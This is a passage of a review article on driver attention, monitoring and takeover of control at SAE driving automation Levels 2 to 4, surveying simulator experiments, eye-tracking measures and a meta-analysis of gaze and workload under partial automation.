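# Driver Monitoring, Trust and Takeover at SAE Automation Levels 2 to 4: Evidence from Driving Simulators

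## What Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of the driver

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for sustained periods, unlike systems that act only briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. Many cars with driving automation still need a person to supervise it or be ready to take over. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, investigate how well people do these jobs. Much of their evidence comes from driving simulators, where they can stage an emergency without hurting anyone.

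The field takes its terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that is usually called J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a competent person could). A level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. One car might offer Level 2 on the open motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park, so the driver's role can change several times in a single trip.

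### Who does what

SAE calls the real-time work of driving the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. SAE treats the fallback as a separate task. The fallback is what must be done when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for.

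A system's operating domain matters as much as its level. As SAE International points out, airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is a much harder technical problem. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, and a higher level does not mean a better system.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed. The driver does the rest of the driving, mostly watching the road, and supervises the system. The system can recognise and respond to only some events. The driver is also the fallback and must act immediately, with or without a warning.

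At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, including detecting and responding to events. The driver need not supervise it, but must respond to a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), the signal to resume control. SAE explains this reduced duty by distinguishing monitoring from being receptive. A person can notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it, and a Level 3 driver likewise only has to be in a fit state to notice a takeover request. The driver must also respond to obvious failures that trigger no alert, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but not to less obvious ones, such as a mirror glass falling off on the motorway.

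At Level 4 (high automation), the system provides its own fallback, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger while it is running and may sleep. If the motorway ends and nobody takes the wheel, the system performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre to bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. "Minimal risk" sounds more reassuring than it should, because the car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane. A commentary from Stanford (2022) calls the concept ambiguous.

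Some Level 3 cars can also sometimes reach a safe stop by themselves. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the example of a failure on a bridge. A car that can pull over only where it finds a shoulder cannot guarantee a safe stop, so it is still classed as Level 3.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Detecting and responding to traffic | Driver, with limited help from the system | System | System |
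| Fallback | Driver, immediately | Driver, after a takeover request or an obvious failure | System |
| Looking away from the road | Brief glances only | Allowed, if the driver can still respond | Allowed, and so is sleep |

These roles apply even when people don't fill them. A driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback. The manufacturer assigns a system's level based on its design, not on measurements, and SAE holds that no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. J3016 therefore defines what the driver is supposed to do but doesn't establish whether drivers can do it.

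In the 2026 edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions*, SAE International replaces the short names of the levels with plainer descriptions and warns readers not to treat these descriptions as the definitions. It now describes Level 4, for example, as automated driving "under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

### One stalled car at three levels

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) and a broken-down car is stopped in the same motorway lane 300 metres ahead. If nothing changes, they will collide in ten seconds. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, stops the car in 150 metres, so it has to begin within five seconds. An emergency stop, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 56 metres, so it can begin just over eight seconds in.

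A Level 2 system may or may not detect the obstacle and brake, and the driver can't count on a warning. The driver has to see the stalled car, judge whether the system is dealing with it and, if in doubt, brake or change lanes. If the system misses the obstacle and the driver does nothing, the car holds its speed and lane and hits it, though automatic emergency braking (a separate system) may prevent or soften the crash. Some Level 2 cars stop by themselves when the driver seems to have given up supervising, but they usually give a series of alerts first, and ten seconds may not be long enough for the whole process.

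A Level 3 system has to detect the stalled car without help. It also has to brake for the car, since SAE International counts urgent responses to traffic as part of normal operation. But it may not be able to get past the car. SAE gives the example of a traffic-jam system that reaches a crash scene it can't handle. The system issues a takeover request, and the driver steers around the scene. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request (United Nations rules for Level 3 use ten seconds). In that time, the driver has to put down the phone, look up, find the stalled car, check the mirrors and decide whether to brake or change lanes.

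J3016 does not guarantee a safe stop if the Level 3 driver does nothing. The car may have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which stops it in its own lane and turns on the hazard lights. This is much better than a collision, but it leaves the car stationary in a motorway lane.

At Level 4 the system brakes, drives around the obstacle if it can and stops if it can't. It may invite the person in the driver's seat to take over, but SAE does not class the invitation as a request to intervene, because safety doesn't depend on the person's response. Sleeping through the invitation only causes a delay. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it may instead contact a remote assistant, a staff member who can suggest a path around the obstacle while the system keeps driving.

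### Why supervising is a different task from driving

Drivers at Levels 2 and 3 have less to do than somebody driving by hand, but their job may not be easier. Research on automation suggested this long before the technology reached ordinary cars.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. People must watch the machine for faults and take over when one occurs, which is when conditions are least normal. Vigilance experiments had already found that even well-motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators who rarely control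 a process by hand lose the skill, and have to step in without a current sense of what the process is doing.

Her argument carries over to cars fairly directly. Manual driving forces the driver to look, because anyone who looks away for too long drifts towards the edge of the lane, notices, and looks back. When the system steers, looking away almost always has no consequence. If a system needed the driver to intervene once in 5,000 kilometres, someone who drove 15,000 kilometres a year with it would have three chances a year to learn that watching was worthwhile, and many uneventful hours in which to learn that it wasn't. Making the system more reliable removes some of the dangerous moments, but it also removes the experiences that would keep the driver alert.

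A Level 2 driver does not have to watch the road continuously. SAE International notes that ordinary drivers also look away briefly, to tune the radio or adjust the heating, and still monitor the road well enough to drive. It is hard to keep checking the road this way when the steering no longer depends on it.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account. Their participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes the choice itself, and then the program failed. Endsley and Kiris measured the participants' situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the motorway, that means seeing the stalled car, realising that it isn't moving, and expecting the van behind to want the next lane too. Participants with low situation awareness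 tended to decide more slowly after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept made a large difference to their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of low awareness was the shift from active to passive processing, because people take in less when they follow a decision than when they have to make it.

That experiment helped establish the phrase "out of the loop". A driver is out of the loop when he or she is neither controlling the car nor following the traffic. A Level 2 driver who has given up the steering but watches the road closely is not out of the loop, because he or she still knows what is going on.

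Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, varied how far drivers were out of the loop. In simulator experiments at the University of Leeds, he obscured the drivers' view with light or heavy fog during short periods of automated driving and gave some drivers another task. Then the view cleared, and the drivers had to decide for themselves whether to resume control behind another vehicle. In critical events, drivers who had been further out of the loop took longer to resume control. Once they had resumed it, however, the groups did not differ in how well they handled the car. These results support the idea that being out of the loop is a matter of degree and delays takeover. They are weaker evidence about long journeys, because the drivers' view was obscured only for short periods.

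The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, reports that drivers have lower attention and situation awareness with Level 2 systems than in manual driving, although findings on their engagement and workload conflict. It also reports that many drivers are unsure what they remain responsible for when using the system.

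Under J3016, a Level 2 driver who is out of the loop is no longer doing the driver's job. A Level 3 driver who is out of the loop may be doing nothing wrong, but safety then depends on how quickly and how well the driver can take over. At Level 4, the person needs to take over only if they want to continue driving after the system reaches the limit of its operational design domain.

### What is on the road in late 2026

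Level 2 systems are already established, and the Department for Transport gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Manufacturers increasingly let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) describes a hands-free system on the new Audi Q9. It works on approved motorway sections in the United States, Canada and Germany, at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) or 130 km/h depending on the country. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and if the driver ignores escalating alerts, the car comes to a controlled stop. Audi holds the driver responsible throughout.

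Such systems are spreading. In November 2026 the Finnish transport authority recognised the provisional Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance system, allowing Tesla to start using it on Finnish roads immediately (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). Japanese carmakers plan to sell cars that drive largely by themselves from fiscal year 2027, under the label "Level 2++" (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan einführen*). J3016 has no such level, and SAE International rejects qualified and fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what. The driver of a "Level 2++" car must still supervise it.

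Level 3 has a much more limited record. Audi introduced a Level 3 system called AI Traffic Jam Pilot with its A8 in 2017 and abandoned it a few years later, so the Q9 is a return to automation at a lower level. In China, two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a report from a Beijing business newspaper. More may follow, as Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in the city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) covers a similar permit for the Chinese manufacturer BYD. Neither permit allows sales. BYD's tests involve much higher speeds than the traffic jams Audi's system was meant for, and at 120 km/h a driver who needs one more second to look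 up travels another 33 metres.

China has also written its first mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which the government plans to apply from July 2027. The final text was public by September 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). According to 蔺, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and a Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver can take over. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, predicts in the TechNode report that Level 3 will reach large scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Audi's experience is a reason to treat that forecast with some caution.

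Level 4 vehicles on public roads are mainly driverless taxis. The American company Waymo runs the best-known ones, which Božović (2026) classifies as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Riders take no part in the driving, and staff outside the car provide any human help it needs.

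## How simulator experiments and eye tracking measure a driver's attention

In a simulator, a researcher can put the same stalled car in front of forty drivers, at the same distance and speed. Researchers cannot observe the drivers' attention directly, so they infer it from things they can record that usually go with it, mainly where the eyes point.

### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest kind of simulator is a desk with a screen, a gaming wheel and pedals. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (Ding, Murzello et al., 2024) used a single 27-inch monitor and CARLA, an open-source program for simulating self-driving cars. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (Araluce, Bergasa et al., 2022) ran CARLA on three 24-inch screens.

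In a fixed-cab simulator, the driver sits in a real car. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) used a Peugeot 308 without its powertrain. The car faces a curved 180-degree screen, and separate monitors show the mirror views.

The University of Leeds has a moving-base simulator, a Jaguar cab inside a four-metre dome. The platform underneath tilts and slides the dome, so the driver feels some of the braking and cornering.

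The choice of simulator affects the eye data. A single monitor shows the mirrors close to the road, so a driver can check them by moving only the eyes. In a cab, the driver often has to turn the head, as in a real car. This difference alone doesn't establish how well either simulator predicts behaviour on the road.

### A typical experiment

*Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard procedure, carried out with 38 drivers at Leeds. In a practice session, the drivers first learned how to switch on the Level 2 system and where to put their hands and feet. Each then did two drives of about 35 minutes, one with a memory task and one without.

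Each drive had ten rounds. In each round the driver steered by hand for 30 seconds, then supervised for about two minutes while the system drove. Then a tone sounded, a steering-wheel icon changed from steady green to flashing red, and the driver had to take over. In four of the rounds a car in front braked sharply. A camera recorded the driver's eyes 60 times a second, and after each drive the driver filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

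Other experiments vary each of these steps, starting with who takes part. Cai and colleagues calculated that they needed 26 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They recruited 40 from a university and the surrounding area, and 34 finished. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, recruited experienced drivers with an average age of 47 through a newspaper advertisement and paid them £25. Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021), in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, had 12 participants with an average age of 21.

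The eye tracker can also limit who takes part. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, accepted only people who could drive without glasses. Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher, in *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, also ruled out beards and heavy mascara for a study on real roads.

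Practice lasted five minutes in *Confident but incomplete*, a study of deadlocks at junctions, and 25 minutes in Merat and colleagues' experiment. It gets people used to the controls, but it can also reveal what the experiment tests. Schnebelen and colleagues' drivers carried out four takeovers in training, so they knew what a takeover request sounded like and how to respond, whereas the buyer of a Level 3 car may not. Researchers can at least withhold their purpose, as in *Confident but incomplete*, where participants were told only that the study was about driving in general.

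The automated stretch before the event can be very short. Liang and colleagues issued the takeover request 30 to 60 seconds into each session, whereas drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' study had about 18 minutes of automated motorway driving before anything went wrong. Short stretches can show how a distracting task affects drivers, but a minute is hardly long enough for boredom or the slow loss of vigilance that worried Bainbridge.

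The assigned task is often an "n-back" memory test. In Liang and colleagues' version, a blue box jumps around a display, and the driver presses a button when it returns to the position it held one or two steps earlier. Goodridge and colleagues used spoken digits and spoken answers, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road. The task is artificial, but researchers can set its difficulty exactly, which they can't do when drivers use their phones.

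The event comes next, often a blocked lane like the one with the stalled car. Liang and colleagues' system gave three beeps and a text alert seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. The simulator logs the steering, the pedals and the car's position, and researchers later use these data to calculate how well the driver coped. Some teams add body sensors, such as the devices Cai and colleagues used to record participants' heart rate, skin conductance and wrist movement.

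Researchers can give drivers questionnaires after every event or only at the end. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers rated their workload after each takeover, once the car had stopped. Liang and colleagues asked drivers how risky each takeover had felt right after it happened, but asked about trust and driving style only after the last session. Drivers remember an event better when asked immediately, but the questions also remind them that the experiment is about takeovers.

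### Why a surprise works only once

In a within-subject design, every driver goes through every condition. In Goodridge and colleagues' experiment, for example, the same people drove with and without the memory task. Drivers differ a great deal from each other, so comparing each driver with himself or herself removes much of the noise, and the experiment needs fewer people. But drivers also change during the experiment. Anyone who does the memory task in the second drive is more practised and more tired by then.

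Researchers deal with this by counterbalancing, so that half the drivers start with one drive and half with the other. With more conditions, they can use a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position. Liang and colleagues ordered each driver's nine takeovers this way.

In a between-subject design, each driver gets only one condition. *Visuomotor coordination on the road* compared 131 visitors to a museum in Bonn who were randomly assigned to drive by hand with 153 who were assigned to ride in an automated car. Nothing can carry over from one condition to the other, but the groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the comparison needs more people.

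Counterbalancing evens out practice and fatigue, but a driver who has met one stalled car will still be looking out for the next. In one of the drives Merat and colleagues tested, the automation switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road centre for ten seconds or more. By the third time, about half the drivers had learned to keep it on by looking ahead. The researchers therefore used only the first transfer of control in each drive for their main comparison.

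Schnebelen and colleagues staged one critical incident, at the end of the automated drive. This keeps the incident unexpected but yields only one observation per driver. Goodridge and colleagues wanted more observations, so they gave each driver 20 takeover requests in about 70 minutes. They also included six harmless rounds per drive so that people wouldn't assume a car in front always meant an emergency. Even so, somebody whose car needed help once in 5,000 kilometres would be far less prepared than these drivers.

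### From a reflection in the eye to a glance

Most eye trackers film the eye under infrared light. *RELAY*, a paper on testing one such device, explains that the pupil usually appears dark, while the cornea (the clear front of the eye) reflects the light as a bright spot. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the spot, and software uses this shift to calculate the direction of gaze.

Eyes differ between people, so eye-tracking software has to be calibrated for each person. *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking* describes the usual method, in which the person looks at a series of target points while a camera records their eyes, and a mapping function links the recordings to the points. Schnebelen and colleagues used 12 points and achieved an accuracy of 1.2 degrees on the central screen and 2.1 degrees towards the sides. At a distance of 100 metres, 1.2 degrees is about 2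 metres, roughly the width of a car, and 2.1 degrees is about the width of a lane. With this accuracy, researchers can distinguish a glance at the road from one at the mirror, but not always a glance at a stalled car from one at the van beside it.

The eye-tracking camera can be mounted on the dashboard or in a pair of glasses. Dashboard trackers lose accuracy and data when the head moves too much, according to *Vision toolkit part 1*. Glasses move with the head, but researchers have to work out which part of the car or screen was in front of the driver's head. Ding and colleagues did this with markers at the corners of their monitor.

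The eye tracker records a stream of gaze points, 50 a second in Cai and colleagues' experiment. The eye moves in quick jumps, called saccades, and takes in detail mainly during the pauses between them, called fixations. Software separates the two by speed. Ahlstrom and colleagues counted a fixation whenever gaze moved slower than 125 degrees a second for longer than 100 milliseconds.

Next, researchers mark out areas of interest, which *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* defines as the regions whose gaze data they plan to examine. In a car these might be the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. A glance is one visit to an area and may contain several fixations. Cai and colleagues drew ten areas, then merged the four in the windscreen into one and the four on a tablet display into another. Merging puts more data in each area, but a look at the scenery then counts the same as a look at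 the car in front.

### What researchers calculate from gaze

**Eyes-off-road time** is how long a driver looks away from the road ahead. Researchers may add it up over a drive or look for single long glances. *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index* reports that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, treats a driver as distracted after one glance away of three seconds or more, or after looking away for more than ten seconds in any 30-second period. A car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres in three seconds. The measure is easy to understand, but it can fail to distinguish a mirror check from a look at a text message.

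**Percent road centre** is the share of a driver's fixation data points that fall within a small circle centred on the spot where the driver looked most often. Merat and colleagues used a 6-degree circle. If 2,100 of 3,000 data points fall inside the circle, percent road centre is 70%. Because the circle is centred separately for each driver, height and seat position have little effect on the measure.

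The result depends on how researchers set up the measure. Ahlstrom and colleagues used a circle with a radius of 8 degrees, which covers nearly 80% more area than Merat and colleagues' 6-degree circle, even if the 6 degrees is also a radius. Ahlstrom and colleagues' seven drivers averaged 36% when the researchers counted only fixations and 44% when they counted every gaze point, including saccades. The two versions rose and fell together almost perfectly, so either can track a driver over time, but a warning threshold set for one would be wrong for the other.

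Schnebelen and colleagues tested how well the share of time drivers spend looking at the road centre distinguishes manual from automated driving. Their drivers looked there 67% of the time when driving manually and 41% when the car drove. Using this share alone, a statistical model misclassified 3 of 24 drives. It made no errors when it also used gaze to the other areas and the movements between them. That is a good result from only 12 people, but because the model had 182 gaze measures to choose from, it needs testing on new drivers.

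**Gaze dispersion** is how widely the fixations spread. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* uses a common measure of it, the standard deviation of the fixations' horizontal positions. This value is higher for a driver who scans from side to side than for one who stares down the lane. Neither a high nor a low value is good or bad in itself, since people scan both when they are checking traffic and when they are looking at the scenery.

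**Pupil size** indicates how hard a driver is thinking, but not where their attention is directed. In Goodridge and colleagues' experiment, the average pupil measured 3.833 mm without the memory task and 4.118 mm with it, and all but three of the 38 drivers had larger pupils during the task. The extra effort went into remembering digits, so a wide pupil doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention to the road. Pupils were larger in emergencies than in harmless takeovers only when drivers had no memory task, so pupil size may also have a ceiling.

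Other influences on pupil size can also easily hide a difference of 0.285 mm. Pupils shrink in bright light, which is why the researchers kept the simulated daylight constant. Pupils also look narrower to a camera when the eye turns away from it. *The pupil-size artefact (PSA) across time, viewing direction, and different eye trackers* considers an angle of 12 degrees, at which the measured size falls by about 2%. Unless the software corrects for this, a 3.8 mm pupil will measure 0.08 mm too small, an error more than a quarter as large as the effect of the memory task.

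**Gaze entropy** expresses how evenly a driver's looking time is spread over the areas of interest. The formula comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of time spent on one area, and Σ means adding up over all the areas. The answer is in bits. The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a share below one is negative. (Ding and colleagues print the formula without it, apparently by mistake.) Suppose a driver divides the time like this:

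| Area | Share of time (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| Road centre | 0.70 | 0.360 |
| Dashboard | 0.10 | 0.332 |
| Rear mirror | 0.10 | 0.332 |
| Left mirror | 0.05 | 0.216 |
| Right mirror | 0.05 | 0.216 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.46 bits** |

An area the driver never looks at adds nothing to the score. A driver who never looked away from the road would score 0, and one who gave all six areas equal time would score the maximum, log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The driver in the table scores a little over half the maximum.

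Entropy does not reflect which area gets the most time or the order in which the driver looks at the areas. If the driver in the table gave 70% to the dashboard and 10% to the road, the result would still be 1.46 bits, even though driving this way would be dangerous. A related measure, gaze transition entropy, describes how predictable the moves between areas are, as *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* explains. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of areas. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* divides the view into squares of 30 by 30 pixels instead of named areas. On a full-HD screen that would make 2,304 squares and a maximum of about 11 bits, so its values are not comparable with those from six areas.

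### Stopping the drive to ask

All these measures describe the eyes, so researchers can question drivers to find out what they know. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The simulation freezes without warning, the display disappears, and the participant answers questions that have right and wrong answers.

With the stalled car ahead, the researcher might ask which lanes had vehicles in them (perception), whether the car in front was moving (understanding), and which vehicle would reach the gap first (anticipation). In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes, turning to the right to write so that they couldn't see the instruments. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT detects differences better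 when the stops come at random than when all the questions are asked at the end.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared 38 ways of measuring situation awareness, drawing on 14 systematic reviews, and found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT. They suggest SAGAT as the current best practice but report concerns about its usability.

Freezing the simulator to ask questions interrupts the drive, and a question about the left mirror teaches the driver to check it. Freezing is a particular problem during a takeover, because the stop would disrupt the manoeuvre being studied. Liang and colleagues avoided this by having drivers rate their own awareness afterwards. But drivers who missed a van behind them don't know they missed it, so they may rate their awareness highly.

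### Does entropy reveal awareness?

If gaze entropy rose and fell with situation awareness, a car could estimate a driver's awareness without asking questions. Ding and colleagues tested this idea with 48 drivers at Level 3. Each driver completed eight scenarios, at 90 km/h on highways and 30 km/h in the city. The system gave a takeover alert a few seconds before a hazard appeared, such as a stopped car or debris. After each scenario, the driver answered two SAGAT questions, for a total score from 0 to 2 in half-point steps. The researchers calculated gaze entropy over six areas in three time windows: the ten seconds before the alert, from the alert until the driver noticed the hazard, and from then to the end.

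They found a statistically significant linear link only in the last window, where entropy accounted for 94.9% of the variation in the scores. The statistics show that the regression line was fitted to just five averages, one for each score level, rather than to hundreds of separate drives. Averaging hides how much individual drivers vary, so the 94.9% does not mean that a car could estimate one driver's awareness from their eyes. On the fitted line, entropy differs by only about 0.1 bits between no correct answers and full marks.

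With five points, the lack of a significant link in the earlier windows doesn't prove that there was none. Those windows are the ones that matter for safety, because by the last one the driver has already seen the hazard, and a driver who has it under control may have more time to look around. The questions came after each scenario, not during a freeze, so they also tested drivers' memory. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that two questions per scenario were few.

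### Lost data, unseen objects and moving thresholds

Eye trackers lose track of a driver's eyes fairly often. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* excluded three people for poor tracking, and the remaining 21 still had no valid gaze data for 13.74% of samples on average. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* had 88 usable driving records but eye data for only 53 people, largely because the original tracker had major failures.

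Gaps in the tracking data bias the results because they do not occur at random. In *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, Shabani and Farhani (2026) found that on real roads a dashboard tracker lost the driver's head for 8.5% of the recording time, especially during movements such as blind-spot checks. If a driver looks at the road for 42 seconds of a minute and elsewhere for 18, and the tracker misses 6 seconds of mirror checks, the road's share comes out at 78% instead of 70%, and the driver seems to have checked the mirrors less than they did.

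Even good eye-tracking data can mislead, because drivers sometimes look straight at something without noticing it, and also notice things at the edge of vision without looking at them. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (2021) gives the example of a driver who glances over the shoulder, using peripheral vision to check for overtaking traffic. The driver's gaze happens to land on the guardrail, so the software records a look at the guardrail. The paper recommends classifying glances by their purpose and asking whether the driver checked every place that mattered for the next manoeuvre. This comes closer to measuring attention, but analysts have to judge the purpose of each glance and may disagree.

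Laboratories also define a fixation differently. *Pilot Study on Gaze Characteristics of Older Drivers While Watching Driving Movies* sets the maximum gaze speed for a fixation at 30 degrees a second, about a quarter of Ahlstrom and colleagues' limit. *Rethinking infrastructure design*, a study of pedestrians, accepts pauses as short as 25 milliseconds, whereas Ahlstrom and colleagues required more than 100. Liang and colleagues set their limit in pixels per second, which can be converted to degrees only if the camera is known. If one experiment reports a road-centre share of 40% and another 60%, the software may account for some of the gap. A difference between two conditions in the same experiment is much safer to interpret, because both use the same tracker and rules.

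## How drivers watch the road at Level 2

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers look at the road less at Level 2 than when driving manually, although supervising the system seems to take about as much mental effort as driving. They took the difference between Level 2 and manual driving within each experiment, then averaged these differences across 41 articles with 1,482 participants. This is a good method because comparisons within one experiment are the most reliable.

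### Averaging 41 articles

Vasta and Biondi searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published between 2010 and May 2024. They kept experiments that compared Level 2 with manual driving and dropped any that gave drivers a distracting task only during automation, because the task could then explain any difference between the two conditions. Of the 41 articles, 19 reported drives on real roads and 22 used simulators.

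The experiments measured attention in different units, such as seconds of looking away, degrees of gaze dispersion and numbers of glances. To make them comparable, Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference in standard deviations, which describe how much results typically vary, and called this a standardised mean change. They averaged the changes with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. The model also accounted for the dependence between results from the same study.

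| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 | Less on the road at Level 2 |
| Non-driving tasks | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 | More at Level 2 |
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 | No clear difference |
| Workload, reaction-time tasks | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 | Slightly higher at Level 2 |
| Workload, body measures | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 | No clear difference |
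| Workload, questionnaires | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 | No clear difference |

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If manual drivers look away from the road 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a change of 0.51 standard deviations would raise the average to about 24%. If the values follow a bell curve, the average Level 2 driver would look away more than about 70% of manual drivers do. The two groups would still overlap a great deal, with many Level 2 drivers looking away less than many manual drivers.

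Nobody can convert the −0.51 into seconds, because it combines so many measures. Vasta and Biondi also counted a wider spread of gaze as looking away, although some of that spread may come from drivers checking traffic.

Glances at the instrument panel rose by 0.66, glances at the road and mirrors fell by 0.62, and glances elsewhere rose by 0.40. Some of the extra glances at the panel may be part of the driver's job, since the panel shows whether the system is on, but the extra glances elsewhere are harder to justify.

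The result for non-driving tasks is much less certain. It comes from only ten samples, and the simulator and road studies gave conflicting results. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies without a clear effect stay unpublished. They found no such signs for gaze.

### Why some studies found little change

The gaze results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Two of the studies in the meta-analysis found little or no shift in gaze away from the road.

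Gaspar and Carney (2019) followed ten drivers on real roads for five days. According to Vasta and Biondi, the drivers' average total time looking away was about the same in both modes, but their glances at the touchscreen and instruments were longer at Level 2, as was the longest total time looking away. The average can stay the same even if a driver looks away for longer at a time. Two drivers may both look away for 12 seconds in a minute, one in twelve short glances and the other in two glances of six seconds. At 108 km/h, the second driver travels 180 metres during each glance without seeing the road.

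Gonçalves and colleagues (2020) tested 29 drivers in a simulator and, according to Vasta and Biondi's summary, found no difference in percent road centre or horizontal gaze dispersion. Chance may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A study with ten drivers would miss an average-sized effect more often than detect it, although one with 29 would usually detect it.

Gaze can also change without leaving the road. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that when the car steers, people look further ahead and follow each point on the road for a shorter time. These changes occur even within the stretch of road that drivers normally use to guide their steering, so checking only whether their eyes are on the road can miss them. The paper suggests that drivers who aren't steering are less certain where the car is heading and look further ahead to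 compensate.

This adjustment may not be enough. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering also looked further ahead. When they took over, they deviated further sideways than manual drivers and had a shorter time to collision.

The length of the drive matters too. Miller and Boyle (2019) found no overall difference between Level 2 and manual driving in how long 48 simulator drivers looked away at a time. Over 40 minutes, however, the glances grew longer at Level 2 but not in manual driving. A ten-minute experiment could have missed this.

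Experience with Level 2 systems may matter for similar reasons. In two of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, only drivers who already knew these systems did more non-driving tasks when the system was on, perhaps because they trusted it more. Many experiments recruit people who have never used one and test them once, so the increase they measure is probably smaller than it would be among owners.

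Automation gives drivers more freedom to look around, which they can use to anticipate traffic as well as to read advertisements. He and colleagues (2022) found that simulator drivers at Level 2 spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic would do next. Eddine and colleagues (2024), also using a simulator, found that drivers spent more time looking at billboards at Level 2. According to the Department for Transport, these drivers were also more likely to recognise the billboards afterwards.

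### Why workload measures disagree

The average difference in workload at Level 2 is only 0.04, which gives little support to the hope that Level 2 makes driving less tiring and leaves people more capacity to watch for hazards. The confidence interval excludes even a small effect of 0.2 in either direction. This is fairly strong evidence against a large change across all the measures together, but weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the measures point in different directions.

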